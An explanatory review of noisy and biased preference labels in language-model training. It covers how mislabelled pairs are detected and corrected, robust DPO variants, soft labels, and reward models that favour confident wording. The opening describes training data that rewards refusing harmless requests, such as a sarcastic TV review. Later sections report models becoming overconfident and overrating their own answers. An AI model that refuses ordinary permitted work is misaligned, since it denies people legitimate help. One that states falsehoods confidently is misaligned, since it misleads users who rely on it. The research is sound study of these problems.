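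Their dataset already contained labels that encourage such refusals. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, a user asks for a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The chosen response declines because sarcasm isn't "appropriate or productive", and the rejected one writes the review. The researchers changed only the other end of the ranking, where they removed or reversed many pairs that rewarded compliance, so pairs like this one stayed in the data. Checking both ends for bad labels might reduce harmful answers without making the model more reluctant in general.

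Correcting unsafe labels doesn't necessarily make a model refuse more harmless questions. After standard DPO on Kumar and colleagues' cleaned pairs, models refused at most 1.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, although they still answered many harmful ones. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, models trained on filtered data were no more likely to refuse than before DPO. Developers should report how often a model refuses harmless questions together with how often it answers harmful ones, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect safety score.

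Whether a label is unsafe also depends on whose standard applies. The votes of LMArena's users accurately record what they wanted to read. Movva and colleagues call many of these votes "misaligned" because they conflict with common safety policies. After the swaps, 1,000 of the labels record the researchers' rule about refusals instead of users' preferences. The swaps may well make the data better for training a public chatbot, but they make it worse evidence of what LMArena's users like.

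The preference labels in OLMo 2's dataset come from GPT-4o, not from users. Its rubric has no separate rating for harm, so GPT-4o may have been right, under that rubric, to score a crude story above a refusal. Xiao and Aranguri call such pairs mislabelled because they apply a different standard, which GPT-5 mini then uses to score the test answers. Adding harm to the original rubric, with instructions on which requests to refuse, could have prevented many of these labels with little extra work.

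## How are mistaken or overconfident labels found and corrected?

Unsafe labels are comparatively easy to look for because developers can describe the fault in advance. When an annotator clicks the wrong button, misreads the question or misses a false date, developers have no specific feature of the responses to search for. Instead, they usually look for pairs where a model's prediction contradicts the annotator's choice.

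### The chance that a label is wrong

Suppose 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong, and a model gives response A a 90% chance of being the one the annotator really prefers. The label says that B won. Either the annotator preferred B and the label is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or the annotator preferred A and the label is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance that the label is wrong is therefore

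0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 69%

If ε is the share of wrong labels and p is the model's probability for the response that lost, the general formula is

Pr(label is wrong) = ε · p / (ε · p + (1 − ε) · (1 − p))

A label favouring A would be wrong only 3% of the time.

The answer depends heavily on the share of labels that are wrong and on A's real chance, and a developer rarely knows either. If only 5% of labels are wrong, the label favouring B has a 32% chance of being wrong, so swapping it would more often add an error than fix one. If the model is overconfident and A's real chance is 70%, the chance that the label is wrong falls from the original 69% to 37%.

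Even a perfect model can't separate mistakes from sincere minority preferences. In the example, 26% of the labels on such pairs favour B. That would happen if 10% of annotators preferred B and 20% of labels were wrong, but also if 26% preferred B and nobody made mistakes. In the second case, "correcting" the labels for B would erase the views of about a quarter of the annotators.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this formula. The method gives each annotator a separate reliability, calculates the chance that each label is correct, and uses these chances as weights in the loss. It then resets each annotator's reliability to the average chance for their labels and repeats the process. This raised win rates by up to 7 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. The paper also proves that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability, but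 only if the model already matches people's real preferences perfectly. The method could easily treat differences in taste as carelessness. Nearly one in five of Community Alignment's annotators appear to prefer prose to lists, and someone who consistently chose prose would get a low reliability.

### Reward gaps, votes and AI judges

The simplest way to find labels that may be wrong is to check the reward gap, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A gap of −2.2 means that the reward model gives the rejected response a 90% chance of being preferred, as in the example above. A small positive gap is weaker evidence of a mistake, since it may only mean that the two responses are about equally good. A reward model trained on the suspect labels can also memorise them and give a wrong label a large positive gap.

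A developer can avoid that problem by combining the votes of several existing reward models, or by having a language model score both responses. But these models' judgments reflect preferences learned from other people or other AI models.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4% of labels are wrong in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection of Reddit votes. The two larger figures seem too high to be rates of random error. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random flips, no predictor could match more than 61% of them, but Sharma and colleagues' regression matched 71% of choices in the helpfulness part. Much of this "noise" is probably disagreement between people, or mistakes that follow a pattern.

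In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each cleaned dataset, then scored its answers with a separate reward model. The first number in each table cell is the average score after removing the suspect pairs, and the second is the average after swapping their labels. People labelled HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and people and AI together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF.

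| Detector | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge (GPT-4o) | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gaps | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Majority of six reward models | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| All six reward models | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |

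Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than swapping their labels. Removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons, including those using a fifth detector, which measures how predictable each response is. Yeh and Li attribute this to faults in many suspect pairs that swapping can't fix. Many of the 50 suspect pairs they read from HelpSteer2 had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. In other pairs, both responses were harmful. That probably explains the very low score after swapping on PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses are often unsafe.

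Swapping did clearly better in one case, when all six reward models contradicted a label in HH-RLHF. This makes sense because unanimous disagreement is stronger evidence than a bare majority that the label is reversed.

Removing pairs by majority vote was the most dependable method. Yeh and Li repeated it with eight training algorithms on all four datasets, and it raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases. With four other base models, it raised the average score in 11 of 16 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

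Some results are hard to explain by label quality, however. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models reject halved the score, but removing every pair that a majority rejects, which includes all of those pairs, raised it by a third. Individual training runs may therefore vary a lot. The evaluation also somewhat favours the voting method, because public reward models select the data and another public reward model grades the outcome.

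One of the 13 methods ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts that a tagging model rates as most complex. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on this subset won or tied against models trained on the uncleaned data more often than models from any other method did. Part of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts. Yeh and Li acknowledge that there is no ground truth for which labels are wrong, so their benchmark can't measure how many errors a method finds or how many correct labels it discards.

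### Correcting labels during training

Instead of cleaning the data first, a developer can change the loss. Label smoothing assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong and trains the model towards a probability of 1 − ε for the chosen response instead of 1. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels:

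loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(label as given) − ε · loss(label swapped)] / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 0.2, the loss for the given label has a weight of 1.33 and the loss for the swapped label has a weight of −0.33. Averaged over random flips, the weighted sum equals the loss that correct labels would have produced. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels then carry no information. Neither method identifies which labels are wrong.

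*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) presents a method for handling mistaken labels during training. The method compares the score difference that DPO already calculates for each pair with the recent average and spread of those differences. It turns the result into three weights, for the possibilities that the label is correct, that it is reversed, and that the pair is close to a tie. The loss uses these weights to mix ordinary DPO, DPO with the label swapped, and a term that pulls the score difference towards zero. For the first 7% of training, the method uses ordinary DPO, because the model's early predictions are a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

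Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on the same data. Robust DPO had the next highest win rate, at 55.5%. On two relatively clean datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO performed about as well as DPO. After Cho and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels in those datasets at random, PLC-DPO won 72.3% of comparisons on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix. A reward model judged nearly all of these comparisons.

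Reliability-weighted DPO followed in October 2026. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight w between 0 and 1:

Pr(observed label) = w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability for the response that the label favours. Suppose p is 0.1. With w = 1, the label keeps its ordinary meaning and has a probability of only 0.1. With w = 0.5, its probability is 0.5 whatever the model predicts, so the model learns nothing from it. With w = 0, the label counts as reversed and its probability is 0.9. A penalty on low weights keeps w at exactly 1 for every label that the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly.

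Luo and colleagues tested both methods on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback after swapping up to 30% of the labels at random. They treated GPT-4's original labels as correct. The table shows win rates against a model trained with DPO on the unswapped labels, so 50% means the two models are equally good.

| Method | No swaps | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
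| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both new methods did at least as well with 30% of the labels swapped as with none. Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO, even though it was given the true error rate.

These win rates don't show that the methods found the swapped labels. Luo and colleagues found that, with 20% of labels swapped, 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on swapped pairs, the same share as if the corrections were random. For reliability-weighted DPO, the share was 43%. Yet the two methods won equally often, so much of the benefit may come from training less forcefully on every pair. Cho and colleagues report better targeting in their own test, where the average "reversed" weight was 0.47 for swapped labels and 0.20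 for the others. But they measured the weight before the step that decides how much of it enters the loss.

Even the better-targeted method is weak for auditing a dataset. It flagged about 30% of the swapped labels and 11–13% of the others, and at most half of its flags were correct.

### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also prove that part of this weakness is unavoidable. Imagine someone who knows the true score difference d between two responses and has to decide from a single label whether it was reversed. If reversed and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible guess is wrong with probability

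1 / (1 + e^|d|)

When d is 1, people choose the better response 73% of the time, so the guess is wrong in 27% of cases. When d is 3, it is still wrong in 5% of cases.

Recovering *every* reversed label in a dataset of n pairs requires score differences of about log n or more. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, a difference at which 99.995% of choices would go the same way and the whole dataset would have about one expected wrong guess. Real datasets contain many close pairs, and if a fixed share of pairs is close, the chance of recovering every reversed label approaches zero as the dataset grows.

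This limit applies when each pair has only one label. Even then, a method can still find some of the obvious errors, and a developer can overcome the limit by collecting more labels. Asking the same annotator to label a pair again can help distinguish slips from minority tastes, because annotators are more likely to repeat a choice that reflects their taste than one they made by mistake.

### Random flips and systematic mistakes

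Swapping labels at random is a convenient test because the researchers know which labels they changed. Human mistakes are harder to detect because they tend to depend on what the responses say. Random flips partly cancel out over many similar pairs, but when mistakes all favour the same kind of response, a model learns them as if they were preferences.

Luo and colleagues tested their method in simulations by measuring how far the estimated preferences were from the true ones. The method closed 53% of the gap between DPO and a model trained on correct labels when labels were flipped at random, but only 28% when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

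Suppose 100 pairs each contrast a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and annotators choose the confident answer in 90 of them. A model trained on these pairs will give the confident answer a 90% chance of winning. A developer who then applied the formula above with a 20% error rate would conclude that each of the ten correct labels is probably wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers noticed the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

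*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to allow for mistakes that follow a pattern by using the content of each pair to estimate the chance that its label is reversed. This works only if the estimate includes whatever the mistakes depend on. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reverses labels in HH-RLHF according to response length, which is a more realistic test than random swaps, though the researchers still chose the pattern.

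### When a 3–2 split becomes a certainty

A label can also be overconfident without being wrong. Suppose five annotators compare two responses, and three prefer response A while two prefer response B. A developer who keeps only the majority's choice records a win for A, just as if all five had agreed. Such labels can harm a reward model's calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probabilities match how often annotators choose each response.

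A soft label keeps the split by setting the target to 0.6:

loss = −0.6 · log σ(d) − 0.4 · log σ(−d)

This loss is smallest when d is 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance for A. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the model towards certainty. A tie can have a target of 0.5, so that the loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

Label smoothing is a poor substitute for the annotators' votes because it softens every label by the same amount. With ε at 0.1, a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote both become 0.9. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people think cyberbullying comments are, points out that smoothing never uses the votes and that five votes are only a sample. If 60% of all annotators would choose A, most of a five-person panel will still choose B 32% of the time.

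Hard labels are more at fault than the Bradley–Terry loss when training treats preferences of 51% and 99% as the same, though *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) attributes the problem to the loss. If five votes split three to two and a developer trains on each vote as a separate label, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the model predicts 60%. Even with one label per pair, a model can learn the right probabilities on average if many pairs are alike, though a large network may memorise each label instead.

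Developers can also record how strong each preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that graded labels, which separate slight preferences from strong ones, improve a reward model's calibration and make it less confident when a preference is subtle. If a dataset has only majority labels, a developer can adjust the model's probabilities after training. In the cyberbullying study, such an adjustment reduced the squared error of the predicted vote shares from 0.294 to 0.182.

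### Do annotators reward confident wording?

A reward model can predict annotators' choices with perfect calibration and still train a chatbot to sound too sure of its facts. If annotators choose confident mistakes 70% of the time, a calibrated reward model will predict that 70% rate. Soft labels don't fix this, because they record the same choices more faithfully.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) is an early study of where this overconfidence comes from. Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and one synthetic set, for phrases that express doubt or certainty. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so annotators seemed to penalise hedging rather than reward certainty. Movva and colleagues later found a similar penalty on uncertainty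 in HH-RLHF.

The difference in the labels is small, but a reward model trained on these datasets showed a much larger one. For answers about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a plain answer would be preferred to a hedged one more than 99% of the time.

A chatbot that hedges less can do harm even if it never claims to be certain. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on confident ones, but looked up the answer about 90% of the time when the chatbot hedged. Participants who saw five confident mistakes early in the game also played worse later, after the chatbot's wording had become reliable. The researchers considered swapping labels to counter the bias, but warned that this could introduce new biases.

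Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, showed that reward models also favour high stated confidence. They added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to otherwise identical responses, and the reward models preferred the version with the higher number whether the response was good or bad. To correct this, they trained a reward model on four versions of each pair:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

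The reward model thus learns to score chosen responses higher when they express high confidence, and rejected responses higher when they express low confidence. After reinforcement learning with the corrected scores, a Llama model's calibration error on school mathematics problems was 6.4 points lower than after standard training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 points.

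The method of Leng and colleagues needs no new labels. This is convenient but limiting, because the method treats the chosen response as the one that deserves confidence. Where annotators preferred a persuasive mistake, it would train the model to express confidence in it.

Newer reward models still favor confident wording. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained such a phrase.

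The researchers reduced the bias without retraining. They averaged the difference in internal activations between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, which gives a direction u of length 1, and removed that direction from every response before scoring it:

new activations = h − (u · h) u

After this change, the reward models tended to give higher scores to direct wording on questions they could answer correctly and to hedged wording on those they got wrong. Fein and colleagues found that a similar edit didn't work well for sycophancy, which they think depends too much on context for one direction to capture.

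### Overconfidence after training

Chatbots become less calibrated when they are trained further after pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with their pretrained versions on multiple-choice questions. Further training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but calibration error by 13.1 points. The usual chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. For the smallest Gemma model, the error rose from 6 points to 42.

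Part of the overconfidence comes from models rating their own answers too highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers as either the model's own or the user's, and the models expressed 16 to 27 points more confidence when the answers were presented as their own. Presenting every answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining. The comparison with pretrained models can't show how much preference data harmed calibration, because the fine-tuned models were also trained on example answers.

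*Forward versus Backward* (2026) isolates the effect of DPO more closely. A model that checked its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. The chosen responses in this experiment were the correct ones, so annotators' dislike of hedging can't explain the drop. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) suggests that this happens because DPO trains a model to rank answers, and the easiest way to rank them well is to put far too much probability on the preferred ones.

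Correct labels may therefore not be enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares ways of rewarding models on questions with known answers. Models rewarded only for being correct became the most overconfident, since nothing discouraged them from claiming certainty. Models whose reward also depended on their stated confidence were well calibrated. One such reward uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.40 when it claims 100% confidence and 0.24, the lowest possible, when it claims 60%. A developer can use this reward only where somebody has checked the answers.
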